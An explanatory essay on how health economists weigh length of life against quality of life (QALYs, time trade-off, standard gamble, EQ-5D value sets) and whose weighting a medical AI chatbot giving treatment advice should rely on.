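# Whose trade-off between length and quality of life should a medical AI act on?

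## Why medical advice depends on how years are weighed against quality of life

Medical treatment can change how long a patient lives and how well. Usually it improves both, as when an antibiotic cures pneumonia. In serious or chronic illness, however, a treatment can improve one and worsen the other. Another round of chemotherapy may add months of life but spoil many of them, and an operation that removes a tumour may leave the patient with a lifelong disability. A recommendation in such a case depends on medical facts, such as survival times and the odds of side effects, and on a view of how much a year in poor health is worth compared with a year in good health.

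Health economists, who study what health care achieves for what it costs, have been putting numbers on that view since about 1970. Their methods are now relevant to AI because many people ask about treatment using chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write answers. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026. Of these, 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and 22% said they use them to get information about treatments. Most questions about treatment presumably don't involve giving up years of life, and only 17% of people aged 65 and over, who face that sacrifice more often than the young, use chatbots for health. Still, AI companies do intend people to use chatbots to compare treatments. In *Launching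 Health in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI advertises that its model can help a user "consider the factors across options a doctor discussed".

A chatbot can list the factors in a medical decision without weighing them. But to recommend an option, it has to weigh years of life against quality of life, as a doctor does, and people disagree about whose weighting it should use.

### Health states, utilities and QALYs

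A *health state* is a description of someone's health over a period, such as "some pain, unable to work". A *utility*, or quality weight, is a number given to that state on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. States that people consider worse than being dead get negative numbers. The number of *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs, is the number of years a person lives in a state multiplied by the utility of that state. *Refined utilitarianism in practice*, a 2026 article on how Britain's National Health Service distributes its resources, gives the standard calculation, in which a treatment that adds 5 years at a weight of 0.8 yields 4 QALYs. If someone passes through several states, the QALYs from each are added, so two years at 0.9 followed by three at 0.6 come to 3.6.

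On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1, a utility of 0.7 means that ten years in a state of health are worth the same as seven years in full health. A patient's rating of her health as seven out of ten does not show how much life she would give up to improve it. A recommendation can be based on a utility because it measures this trade-off between length and quality of life.

The multiplication also rests on the strong simplifying assumption that every year in a given state of health counts the same. A woman determined to see her grandson born next spring does not value her time that way, and neither does a man who could bear pain for one year but not for ten. Economists accept this distortion to get a common unit. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* explains that a single measure covering both death and illness lets analysts compare the benefits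 of very different treatments in very different settings.

### Six impaired years or four and a half healthy ones

A hypothetical patient has two options. Option A gives her 6 more years with a lasting impairment, and option B gives her 4.5 more years in full health. If *w* is the utility of life with the impairment, option A is worth 6*w* QALYs and option B is worth 4.5, so A is better only if *w* is greater than 0.75.

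If *w* is 0.65, Option A comes to 3.9 QALYs and the advice is B, but if *w* is 0.89, Option A comes to 5.34 QALYs and the advice is A. The patient's prognosis, impairment and body are the same in both calculations, so a doctor could know everything about her disease and still be unable to say which option is better for her.

The break-even weight of 0.75 is the years under B divided by the years under A, so it can be calculated before asking anyone about their preferences. If A offered 9 years instead of 6, the break-even weight would be 0.5, and someone who put *w* at 0.65 would agree with someone who put it at 0.89 that A is better. If A offered only 5 years, the break-even weight would be 0.9 and both would choose B. Their disagreement changes the advice only when A offers between about 5.1 and 6.9 years. In the original case, it is enough to know whether the patient would give up a year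 and a half out of six to be rid of the impairment, so she doesn't have to give a precise weight.

Real treatments have uncertain outcomes. Medical decision analysis, which goes back to the 1950s, keeps the probability of each outcome separate from its utility and combines the two only at the end. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, argue that this separation has lessons for AI in medicine, though they do not expect doctors to start drawing decision trees. If option A in the invented case is an operation that kills one patient in ten during surgery, its expected value falls from 6*w* to 5.4*w*, and the break-even weight rises to about 0.83. A better estimate of the surgical risk would change that threshold again, but it would not show whether the patient's own weight is above or below it.

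### Where the weight can come from

No scan or blood test can measure *w*. Its value could be the average that members of the public give when researchers describe the impairment to them, or the average among patients who live with it, which tends to be higher. It could also be this patient's own answer or, if she cannot give one, a prediction of what she would say. Or it could be a value that her doctor or an AI model assumes without saying so.

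The methods for estimating and applying the public's average trade-off are the most developed. Asking each patient takes time, as Yu and colleagues point out, so researchers commonly survey a random sample of the population instead. They ask, for instance, how many years of life people would give up to live in full health (the time trade-off) or what risk of death they would accept for it (the standard gamble). From the answers, they estimate utilities for the health states described by a standard questionnaire. Analysts can then apply those utilities to patients who were never interviewed.

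Official bodies do not agree that this is the right average. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020), a review of 82 articles that argue for using the public's valuations or those of patients, contrasts two agencies that judge whether treatments are worth paying for. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, in England and Wales, recommends using the general public's preferences. Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency prefers weights from people who have the condition. The same drug, with the same trial results, could therefore be credited with a different number of QALYs in England than in Sweden.

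The usual labels, "patient values" and "public values", also blur the difference between who is asked and whether they are valuing their own health or a described state. A random sample of the public will include some people who have the condition, and patients can value states other than their own. Helgesson and colleagues note that some recent studies asked members of the general public to value their own current health. Two averages can therefore differ because different people answered, or because one group judged a description and the other its own life. An AI developer who takes utilities from a published table adopts both choices, probably without noticing.

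Doctors also make unstated assumptions. A doctor who recommends option B to the invented patient is acting as if *w* were below 0.75, even if the doctor never thought of the number. Yu and colleagues observe that in much of medical decision-making, people express value judgements only indirectly. A language model's assumption is harder to trace to anyone. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across a vast quantity of text, then adjust it using example answers that people write and people's rankings of the model's own answers. For InstructGPT, an early model from OpenAI, only about 40 contractors supplied this human input. The procedure doesn't require anyone to decide what a year with a given impairment is worth, but the finished model will still recommend A or B if a patient asks. Researchers have begun to measure which way such recommendations lean.

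### Dividing a budget and advising a patient

Utilities are used both to divide a limited health budget among many people and to advise one person about her own treatment. The two uses are easy to confuse because the arithmetic is the same.

Economists developed most of the valuation methods to help allocate health care resources. *The QALY at 50* traces the time trade-off and the standard gamble to two papers from 1970, and reports that many countries have since adopted such methods to assess new technologies and public health programmes, often against a funding threshold. The QALY began in the early 1970s as an index of how well health care was performing. In 1977 it was proposed as an outcome for cost-effectiveness analysis, and its use grew in the 1990s as governments took up formal assessment of new treatments. *Health economics and health preference concepts to orthopedics practitioners*,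 an introduction for surgeons, states that the QALY was not designed for decisions about a single patient, although analysts have sometimes used it for them.

In the invented case, suppose that half of all patients with the condition would put *w* at 0.65 and half at 0.89, and that the health service can afford to offer only one of the two options. The average weight is 0.77, just above the break-even point. Funding A yields 4.62 QALYs per patient and funding B yields 4.5, so a planner who wants the most health for the money should use the average and fund A.

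If both options are available and a doctor uses the same average to advise the same patients one at a time, she recommends A to every one of them. Judged by their own weights, half of them get 3.9 QALYs when they could have had 4.5. If she had asked each patient and advised accordingly, the group would have averaged 4.92 QALYs. The average was accurate in both settings, but only the planner had to choose one option for everybody.

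Allocating a health budget also differs politically from advising one patient. People who favour the public's valuations often argue that the public pays, through taxes or insurance premiums, and worry that patients have an interest in how their own condition scores. Both arguments are about a shared budget, and they are much weaker when a woman is choosing between two treatments that the health service would fund anyway. In 1996, an American expert panel on cost-effectiveness issued the best-known endorsement of public preferences, explicitly recommending them "for purposes of resource allocation".

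QALYs can still be useful at the bedside. *Meta-analysis of predictive models to assess the clinical validity and utility*, a paper about a risk score for prostate cancer, acknowledges that the QALY was mainly meant for economic evaluation, but uses expected QALYs to judge clinical decisions in what it calls a patient-centred approach. It aims to find the score above which one therapy does better than another. Everyone on the same side of such a cut-off gets the same recommendation, so the calculation needs weights that represent a whole group, and the recommendation may be wrong for a patient with unusual priorities. Clinical guidelines in general raise the same difficulty, because they are advice written for thousands of people at once. Yu and colleagues see a problem of autonomy whenever someone applies a group's utilities to an individual who may not share them.

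### The growth-hormone case

An example in the same article shows how easily an AI model can shift from one task to the other. Yu and colleagues begin with an eight-year-old boy whom they consider an uncontroversial case for treatment. He is shorter than 97% of boys his age and has very little growth hormone because of a rare mutation. Their second patient is a 14-year-old boy whose height has stayed at the 10th percentile, so about nine in ten boys his age are taller. He has no known mutation that affects height and no sign of delayed bone growth. His growth hormone level peaks at 8 on a stimulation test, below the American cut-off of 10 but above the cut-off of 7 that many other countries use.

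Treatment would mean daily injections for two years at doses above what the body makes, with rare adverse effects and perhaps little or no gain in adult height. Some of the controversy is about the diagnosis, but Yu and colleagues think at least as much comes from how different parties weigh the benefit against the burden.

They put the second boy's case to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and told it to answer in turn as the treating physician, the insurance company and the boy's parents, with the same clinical details each time. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), the model recommended growth hormone when answering as a paediatric endocrinologist and gave a scientifically grounded rationale for refusing it when answering as the insurer.

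This is modest evidence. It comes from one case and one model, since superseded, and the model was following instructions. It would have played the insurer's representative poorly if it had reasoned exactly like the boy's doctor. The boy's survival was also not at stake, so the example concerns benefit against burden, not length of life against quality. It does show that a single model can argue competently from incompatible weightings, and that a line of text is enough to switch between them. Yu and colleagues regard this flexibility as desirable in itself. They also expect companies to customise such models and embed them in larger systems, where a patient might read the answer without seeing the instruction that shaped it.

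Health insurers already use AI to automate decisions about which care to authorise, Harvard Magazine reports, and patients and clinicians have sued over the refusals. Isaac Kohane, a biomedical informatician at Harvard and one of Yu's co-authors, told the magazine that a three percent fall in authorisations across a whole system could redirect billions of dollars. When prompted, GPT-4 did both the insurer's job of dividing a budget and the endocrinologist's job of advising a patient, but it was not asked in any of the three prompts to speak for the boy. Yu and colleagues imagine that he might think even the chance of two extra centimetres worth the trouble of taking the injections.

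## How valuation methods turn choices into numbers

Researchers rarely ask people directly for *w*, the utility of living with some impairment, because few people have ever rated their health on a scale from dead to perfect health. Instead, they usually ask people to choose between possible lives and calculate *w* from the choices. The arithmetic is simple, but it relies on assumptions about how people value time. The *w* calculated for the patient in the invented case could be above or below her break-even weight of 0.75, depending on which question she is asked.

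### Four ways of asking

The most widely used method is the *time trade-off*, or TTO. *Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011) describes a respondent comparing a number of years in the health state with a shorter life in full health, while the interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until she finds the two equally good. If *x* healthy years are as good to her as *t* years in the state, the state's utility is *w* = *x*/*t*. Someone who finds 8 healthy years as good as 10 years in a wheelchair therefore gives life in a wheelchair a utility of 0.8. The choice between 6 impaired years and 4.5 healthy ones is one step of a time trade-off that uses 6 years instead of the usual 10.

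Some respondents would rather die at once than spend ten years in the worst states, so no number of healthy years is low enough to match those ten years. Bailey, Jonker and colleagues (2024), in *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study for Trinidad and Tobago*, used the *composite* TTO, which adds a second task for these cases. The interviewer puts ten years of full health before the ten bad years and finds the number of healthy years, *x*, that the respondent considers as good as the whole twenty. If *w* is the utility of the bad state, then 10 + 10*w* = *x*, so *w* = (*x* − 10)/10. For example, if 4 healthy years are as good as the twenty, the state has a utility of −0.6. The scale stops at −1, where *x* is 0 and the respondent has no years left to trade. About 6% of the answers in Trinidad and Tobago were at that floor, and some of those respondents would presumably have gone lower.

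The positive half of the scale therefore comes from the ordinary task, in which the bad years start now, and the negative half from a task in which they start in ten years. *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off* (Lipman, Attema and Versteegh, 2022) points out that the two halves may not be comparable if a respondent cares less (or more) about the distant future than about the next few years.

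The *standard gamble* measures how much risk of death a respondent would accept for a cure. She can live in the impaired state for certain, or take a treatment that restores full health with probability *p* and kills her immediately with probability 1 − *p*. The interviewer varies *p* until she is indifferent. The calculation relies on expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, in which a gamble's value is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Full health counts as 1 and death as 0, so the gamble is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0, and the utility of the impaired state, *w*, equals *p*. A respondent who would accept at most a 15% risk of death for a cure gives the condition a utility of 0.85.

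A *visual analogue scale* is a line, often 100 millimetres long, with death or the worst imaginable health at one end and full health at the other. The respondent marks where the health state belongs, and on a 100-millimetre line, a mark 70 millimetres from the death end gives 0.70. The method is quick and easy to understand, but the respondent gives nothing up, so the 0.70 is not evidence that she would exchange ten years in that state for seven in full health. *A new method for valuing health* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2018) traces this method to psychology and the others to economic theories of choice.

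In a *discrete choice experiment*, respondents choose between two described lives, say ten years with severe pain and six years in full health, then between another two, for about a dozen rounds. They don't have to find a point of indifference. When length of life is one of the features, analysts usually assume that each option is worth its years multiplied by the weight of its health state, and they look for the weights that best predict everybody's choices. If respondents split evenly between the two lives above, severe pain gets a weight of 0.6. Some versions leave out length of life. Bailey's team asked only which of two health states people preferred. Those choices rank the states but don't place them on a scale between dead and full health, so the team combined them with TTO answers.

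Each choice shows only which option someone prefers, not by how much, so analysts need many choices and normally pool them across people. In *Does context matter?*, Kinchin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,371 adults in Australia, Ireland and the UK and fitted a model that assumes everyone in a sample has the same preferences. That simplification was sensible for comparing averages, but it would be a strange assumption to make when advising one woman about her operation.

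### When a weight times years describes a preference

Every one of these numbers ends up in the same multiplication. Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein (1980), in *Utility Functions for Life Years and Health Status*, worked out what a person's preferences must be like for a single utility function to cover both length and quality of life. Bleichrodt, Wakker and Johannesson (1997), in *Characterizing QALYs by Risk Neutrality*, set out the three conditions that economists took from that work for the plain QALY formula:

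- *Mutual independence.* Her attitude to gambles over length of life does not depend on how healthy she is, and her attitude to gambles over health does not depend on how long she will live.
- *Constant proportional trade-off.* If she would give up three years out of ten to be well, she would also give up six out of twenty, and three months out of ten.
- *Risk neutrality over years.* In any given state of health, a coin toss between 4 years and 20 is exactly as good to her as 12 years for certain.

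Bleichrodt and colleagues then showed that independence and constant proportional trade-off follow from risk neutrality with almost no further assumptions. If someone is risk neutral, a graph of how much she values each length of life in a given state of health is a straight line. Living zero years in one state is the same as living zero years in any other, so the lines for all states start from the same point. They can therefore differ only in slope, which is *w*.

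The proof makes the model easy to attack, as its authors knew. Anyone who prefers the certain 12 years to the coin toss has a curved line, which no single slope can describe. They report that people generally fail this test, and conclude that QALYs are at best an approximation, usable where the violations are not too extreme. Analysts can fix part of the problem by discounting, which gives later years less weight than earlier ones. This helps when the curve is gentle and regular, but not when a person's preferences have a kink or a turning point.

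### Refusing to trade

Many people will not give up any time at all. In *Acute and chronic impact of cardiovascular events on health state utilities*, 87% of participants would trade some time to avoid living with the long-term effects of a stroke, but only 51% would do so for acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. The TTO formula turns each refusal into a utility of 1, the same as full health. Some who refused may have thought the condition that mild, but someone who badly wants to be rid of it but is unwilling to give up months of life would get the same score.

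In a study by Lipman and colleagues, 149 members of the Dutch public valued six health states, and 15% of their answers were refusals of this kind. One more respondent ended the interview early because trading years of life was against their religion, a conviction that a utility of 1 would also represent poorly.

People may refuse to trade because of a threshold: they won't give up any life for a modest improvement unless they have years to spare. If so, the share of life they give up should grow with the number of years they have. Essink-Bot, Stuifbergen and colleagues (2007), in *Individual differences in the use of the response scale determine valuations*, asked the same people in Rotterdam about a ten-year horizon and about their whole remaining life expectancy. Values were generally lower with the longer horizon, meaning that people gave up a larger share of it. Matza, Boye and colleagues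 (2015), in *The time horizon matters*, found the same tendency when Britons valued osteoarthritis. By contrast, van der Pol and Roux, in *Time preference bias in Time Trade Off*, found that constant proportional trade-off held, meaning that the share given up didn't depend on the horizon. This condition probably holds roughly for many people over horizons of several years, but these studies provide little evidence about horizons of several months.

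### States people can bear for a while

Some people can tolerate a health state for a short time but not a long one. Economists call this limit *maximal endurable time*. Peasgood, Carlton and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states*, interviewed 21 Australian adults as they chose between lives of different lengths. Almost half preferred a very poor state to immediate death but wanted less time in it. One spoke of being able to "soldier on". The limits ranged from three months to two years.

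A person can reasonably want six months in a state but not six years, and the QALY formula cannot represent that preference. If *w* is positive, every extra month in the state adds value, and if *w* is negative, every month subtracts it, including the first. The sample was small and the interviewers were looking for the pattern, so "almost half" is not an estimate for the population. Still, a preference that comes up so readily in conversation can't be very rare.

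Some respondents also don't multiply quality of life by duration. Some of the people Peasgood and colleagues interviewed treated duration as a separate item to weigh against pain or trouble walking, without considering how long the pain would last. They cite an earlier analysis of similar choice data that fitted best when it assumed most people did this. For these respondents, severe pain counts as much against a one-year life as against a ten-year one. The analyst's software still produces a weight from their choices because it assumes that they multiplied.

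### A patient with eight months to live

Suppose a woman with advanced cancer says, in answer to the standard ten-year question, that seven healthy years would be as good as ten in her present state. Her answer gives that state a utility of 0.70. Applying this figure to the eight months she has left implies that she would give up 2.4 months to spend the remaining 5.6 in full health.

She might well refuse to give up 2.4 months out of eight, because that may take away the time she was counting on, whereas giving up three years out of ten would leave her seven for whatever matters to her. Most of the Australians interviewed thought the last few weeks of life had a value of their own, as time for saying goodbye, putting affairs in order and handing over computer passwords. The ten-year question also offers this woman far more life than she expects to get, so giving up three of those years is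 a different experience from giving up weeks she expected to have.

The error is worse when the ten-year answer is negative. Suppose she finds 8 healthy years as good as 10 healthy years followed by 10 bedridden ones, which gives being bedridden a value of −0.2. A program that multiplied −0.2 by her remaining eight months would count them as a loss and favour whichever treatment ended her life sooner, even if her maximal endurable time is a year and she therefore wants all eight months.

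Kinchin and colleagues have evidence that a ten-year question may overvalue short lives, not undervalue them as it seemed to so far. They asked people to value health states twice, once with no context and once while imagining a terminal illness. When Australians imagined having three months to live and limited support, the share of states they rated worse than dead rose from 15.5% to 32.5%. The changes were smaller in Ireland. Life expectancy had more effect than the level of support. The respondents were members of the public imagining a frightening situation, so their answers may reflect dread of dying badly more than how patients value their last months. Either way, the ten-year number is unreliable here, and no fixed adjustment can correct it because even the direction of the error is in doubt. The obvious remedy is to ask the woman about eight months.

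### Why the standard gamble gives higher values

When the same people answer both questions, the standard gamble usually gives higher utilities than the time trade-off. The traditional explanation was that people discount the future. In a time trade-off, the years a respondent gives up come at the end of her life. If she doesn't much value distant years, she gives up more of them, and the health state looks worse than she finds it.

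If someone judges 7 healthy years equal to 10 impaired ones, the formula gives the impaired state a utility of 0.70. But suppose she discounts at 5% a year, so that each year is worth the one before it divided by 1.05. Ten years are then worth 8.11 times as much as the first year alone, and seven are worth 6.08 times as much. Her true utility for the impaired state is therefore 6.08/8.11, or about 0.75.

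Even with the corrected weight, the invented patient still prefers the shorter, healthier life, because discounting also reduces the value of the extra years that option A would add at the end. Discounting both options at 5% raises her break-even weight from 0.75 to about 0.78. A developer who corrected the weight but kept counting undiscounted years would report a tie to a patient who has a clear preference.

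Han Bleichrodt, a Dutch health economist, thought the traditional explanation was incomplete. In *A new explanation for the difference* (Bleichrodt, 2002), he observed that the standard gamble assumes nothing about how people value time, so if discounting were the only cause of the difference, it could never reflect people's preferences less accurately than the time trade-off (TTO). Yet several studies had found that TTO values agreed better with people's preferences. He argued that three well-documented habits in how people choose also distort their answers.

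*Probability weighting* is people's tendency to overweight small probabilities and underweight those above roughly a third. Suppose a man says he needs a 70% chance of cure before he will gamble, but a 70% chance feels to him like 55%. The formula assigns his health state a value of 0.70, although it is worth only 0.55 to him. Standard gamble answers are usually well above a third, so probability weighting normally inflates them. It does not affect the time trade-off, which involves no probabilities.

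*Loss aversion* means that losses weigh more than gains of the same size. Bleichrodt assumed that respondents take the impaired life as their starting point, since it stays fixed while the alternative varies. Death in the gamble and the years given up in the time trade-off then count as losses. People demand better odds or more healthy years in return, which raises the utility measured by both methods. If the interviewer instead asks how many impaired years would match seven healthy ones, respondents stand to lose full health, and loss aversion lowers the utility.

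*Scale compatibility* means that people pay more attention to the unit they answer in. Time trade-off answers are in years, so respondents give more weight to years and give up fewer of them, which raises the value. In the gamble the answer is a probability, and the effect depends on whether respondents focus on the chance of cure, the chance of death or the certainty of staying as they are.

| Influence | Standard gamble | Time trade-off |
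|---|---|---|
| Discounting of later years | No effect | Lowers the value |
| Probability weighting | Usually raises it | No effect |
| Loss aversion | Raises it | Raises it |
| Scale compatibility | Unclear | Raises it |

On this account, the standard gamble overstates utility, while the time trade-off (TTO) has errors in opposite directions that may roughly cancel. Correcting a TTO value for discounting alone could therefore make it less accurate. The 0.75 in the example is correct if discounting is the only thing distorting the person's answer. If she is also loss averse, her true utility could be back at 0.70 or lower.

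The first full test gave this theory partial support. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured how 97 Dutch students valued years, weighted probabilities and reacted to losses, and then corrected each student's answers. For a mild state, with slight problems in walking and usual activities, the uncorrected averages were 0.75 by standard gamble and 0.665 by time trade-off. After correction they were 0.506 and 0.492, and the difference was no longer significant. But correcting for the way students valued years lowered the time trade-off values, whereas under Bleichrodt's account it should raise them. The corrected values are also hard to believe, which makes the agreement between the two methods less reassuring. A value of 0.492 would mean giving up about half of one's remaining life to be rid of these slight problems, and the official Dutch value for the state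 is 0.876.

The study of the Dutch public from 2022 is a better guide to ordinary people, and they turned out to differ a good deal. With ten years as the reference point, 82% were loss averse. As for discounting, 37% gave more weight to the near future, 13% weighted all years equally and 49% gave more weight to *later* years. For that last group the 5% example runs backwards, and the raw TTO value is too high. (Averaged over a sample, the adjustment for time preference can be slight. Van der Pol and Roux put it at around 0.03.)

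Lipman and colleagues also showed respondents the utilities implied by their answers and let them revise those utilities, which most valuation studies don't do. Most of those who made changes lowered their utilities, as the theory predicts, but by less than the formula did. For one moderate state, the average was 0.80 at first, 0.76 after respondents' revisions, and 0.70 when corrected by formula instead. The researchers suspect that the formula overcorrects. It seems safer to let a person check her own utility than to adjust it using a theory about the average respondent, and Bleichrodt himself warned that the biases may differ in individuals.

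### Family and phrasing

Even an unbiased time trade-off would measure more than health, because people's reasons for wanting to live longer would affect their answers. *Time trade-off with someone to live for* (Hansen, Stavem and Rand, 2021) analysed interviews with 430 Norwegians, each of whom valued ten described health states. Respondents with neither a partner nor children under 18 gave up an average of 7.2 years per state, while those with both gave up 5.4. The group with neither rated 22% of the states as worse than dead, compared with 15% for all other respondents. The difference remained after adjustment for age, sex and education, and it was larger than the effect of sex or education.

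Hansen and colleagues see parents' reluctance to give up years of life as a possible source of bias, because a survey with too few parents would give a country the wrong values. But if a mother would accept years of pain to see her children grow up, that is her own trade-off between length and quality of life, and a weight that left it out would be less useful for advising her. Some earlier studies found the opposite effect in people with partners, who were more willing to give up years, perhaps to spare their families the burden of caring for them.

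Phrasing also changes valuations, and it is harder to find a use for that effect. In *Influence of elicitation procedure and phrasing on health state valuations* (2019), Chinese patients with type 2 diabetes valued their own current health. Interviewers asked half of them directly how many healthy years would equal ten years in their current health, and took the other half through a series of choices between a "Life A" and a "Life B". The two groups were similar in age and rated their health alike, but the average utility was 0.87 with the direct question and 0.70 with the series of choices. Interviewers had noticed that some patients disliked the suggestion that they could "give up" time, so the researchers tried a third version on 33 more patients. This version kept the direct question but presented two lives to compare and left out the words "give up". The average utility was 0.74.

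The third group was small, but most of the gap seems to have come from a few words and the page layout rather than from the difference between naming a number and making choices. Earlier studies with described states found effects in the same direction. In one on heart failure, 57% of people would trade years when choosing between two options, but only 26% would when naming a number. If the invented patient answered like the average person in each Chinese group, her answers would favor option A with the direct question and option B with the series of choices.

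Scores also depend on how each person tends to answer. Essink-Bot and colleagues broke down the variation in their Rotterdam data and found that the health states accounted for 36.8% of it, the method for 1.6% and the respondents' age group for 0.2%. Most of the rest came from individual patterns, such as a tendency to give high or low time trade-off scores whatever the state. A person who scores every state high may be using the scale in an odd way or may just love being alive, and we can't tell which from one round of questions.

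### What the theory leaves open

On theoretical grounds, the time horizon in the question should be close to the one the person faces. A refusal to trade or a turning point should be recorded as such, not converted into a utility of 1 or a negative average. Devlin and colleagues doubt that most respondents have a stable utility that the right question could uncover. They think people build their answers on the spot, which would explain why wording matters so much. In a pilot with 76 people in England, they asked directly how much each aspect of health mattered, showed respondents charts of their answers and encouraged them to change their minds. This method suits a conversation with one patient at least as well as it suits a survey.

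Loss aversion also makes it matter who is asked. A patient who values her own health is trading years from the life she is living, while a member of the public is trading imaginary ones. Peeters notes that patients may therefore be more reluctant to trade, and that for some it may feel like tempting fate. So the two groups could give different utilities even if they agreed about how bad the condition is. Bleichrodt treats loss aversion as a bias that should not influence recommendations, but Lipman, Brouwer and Attema use the same mathematics and decline to call it irrational. Experiments will not settle this disagreement, because it is about whether giving more weight to losses is a mistake to correct or part of what a person wants.

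Peeters argues that whether patients' or the public's valuations are more valid depends on why they differ, and in particular on whether the gap comes from errors in the method or from how people think about illness. That is right, but it also matters what the valuation is for. The conditions for the QALY formula all concern one person's preferences. Pliskin and colleagues had in mind coronary artery disease and kidney disease, in which the choice of treatment may depend on the patient's own trade-off between years and health. The theory gives no reason to use another person's *w*, or an average, in place of the patient's own. A health service has reasons to use an average, but they come from outside the theory.

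## What surveys of the public and of patients find

Many surveys describe health with the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the current version, the EQ-5D-5L, each question has five possible answers, from no problems to extreme problems (or being unable to do the activity at all). The answers form one of 3,125 five-digit codes, from 11111 for full health to 55555 for the worst state. Slight trouble walking and severe pain, with no other problems, is 21141. The older EQ-5D-3L has three answers per question and 243 codes.

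### From five answers to one number

A *value set* is a table that turns each code into a utility. ISPOR, the professional society for health economists, explains the usual method in *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026). Full health counts as 1, and each problem lowers the utility, with worse problems lowering it more.

The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) has recalculated the deductions in Britain's first table, from the early 1990s. Someone with some problems walking loses 0.069, some problems with usual activities take off another 0.036, and moderate pain takes off 0.123. She also loses a flat 0.081 for being short of full health, which leaves her with a utility of 0.69. If her pain becomes extreme, the deduction for pain rises to 0.385, and she loses another 0.269 because one of her problems has reached the worst level. Her utility falls to 0.16, so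 ten years in that state count for less than two healthy ones.

The newest British table is in *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, by Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026). They interviewed 1,200 adults between January and September 2023, mostly by video call, and chose the sample to represent the public in all four UK nations. Each participant valued ten health states using the composite time trade-off. The team dropped any answers that participants said they would reconsider.

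The participants valued 102 states. A statistical model used their answers to estimate how much each problem should lower a state's value, and those deductions provide the values for the 97% of the table that nobody valued directly. This is standard practice, but *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) reports that critics have questioned whether researchers have done enough to justify and test the extrapolation.

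The worst state in the new table has a utility of −0.567. In the composite task, someone would give it that score by judging 4.3 healthy years to be as good as ten healthy years followed by ten in that state. The public in other countries answers differently. *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study in Nigeria*, which also used 1,200 interviews, reports a utility of −0.733 for the worst state, equivalent to accepting 2.7 healthy years.

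Since 27 August 2026, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has required the new table in its standard analyses for adults. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Contemporary EQ-5D-5L reference values for adults in Scotland*, note that transitional arrangements apply. A table for England had been available since *Valuing health-related quality of life* (2018), but an official review criticised some of the interviews behind it and the handling of illogical answers, and NICE told companies to convert their data to the 1990s table instead. Until August 2026, its judgements about new drugs therefore relied on answers people had given interviewers roughly thirty years earlier.

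### Two tables for the same patients

Cheng and colleagues used both the new UK table and the 2018 English one to score the EQ-5D-5L answers of 7,169 adults in a national health survey. The averages were almost identical, at 0.891 and 0.885. But among the 159 people who described their health as very bad, the average was 0.243 on the UK table and 0.313 on the English one. Most of the difference in severe states came from pain, for which the UK table subtracts more.

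A difference of 0.07 can change a recommendation. Suppose a patient can have either six years in very bad health or 1.7 years in full health, which equals 1.7 QALYs. The six years are worth 1.46 QALYs on the UK table, so she should take the shorter life, but 1.88 on the English table, so she should take the longer one. Both tables come from representative samples of the public who did time trade-offs, though the English study also used a discrete choice experiment and a different statistical model. Cheng and colleagues point out that no external standard exists to show which table is more accurate.

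Replacing the 1990s table had a larger effect, and it changed the balance between length and quality. The old and new tables have almost the same worst value, but the new one gives most imperfect states a higher utility. According to Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, the average across all possible states rose from 0.137 to 0.322. Suppose an illness has a utility of 0.5 untreated and 0.8 treated on an old table, and 0.6 and 0.84 on a new one. An extra year with the untreated illness would now be worth 0.6 QALYs instead of 0.5, while a year's relief from symptoms would be worth 0.24 instead of 0.3.

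When Biz and colleagues recalculated 39 past NICE decisions, the health gain rose by an average of 12.5% for the 17 that concerned cancer drugs, which mostly extend life. For the 11 that concerned non-cancer treatments with no effect on survival, such as those for migraine, ulcerative colitis and eczema, the health gain fell by 37.5% and the cost of each QALY rose by 61%. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) says that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out, but describes the new table as a more accurate picture of what the public wants.

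It is unclear how much of this change reflects a change in people's attitudes. The Office of Health Economics, a London research institute, notes in *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* that anxiety, depression and usual activities now count for relatively more and mobility and self-care for relatively less, while pain is still the biggest concern. It adds that the new questionnaire and interview methods may explain part of the shift. A medical AI that moved from the old table to the new one would favour longer life in poor health more than before, and its users could not tell whether attitudes or methods were responsible.

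OHE also points out that the surveys behind these tables ask participants to imagine their own lives, not to say how the health service should spend its money. When researchers do ask about spending on care at the end of life, many people would put quality ahead of extra time, whereas the new table tends to favour drugs that extend life. So although agencies use the tables to divide budgets, the survey question is closer to the one a patient faces. But the answers come from other people, who had usually never been in the state they were asked about.

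### Do patients value the same health more highly?

Patients typically rate their condition higher than other people rate it. *It must be awful for them* (Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2006) cites examples going back to the 1970s, including studies of dialysis (Sackett and Torrance, 1978) and colostomies (Boyd and colleagues, 1990). Many of these studies are small or cover a single disease, so two teams have pooled them, and their results conflict.

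Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues (2006), in *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*, combined 78 estimates from 33 articles. The average difference between patients' and the public's values was practically zero, both when the two groups valued described health states and when patients valued their own health and the public valued a description. They concluded that either group's values could guide the allocation of scarce resources.

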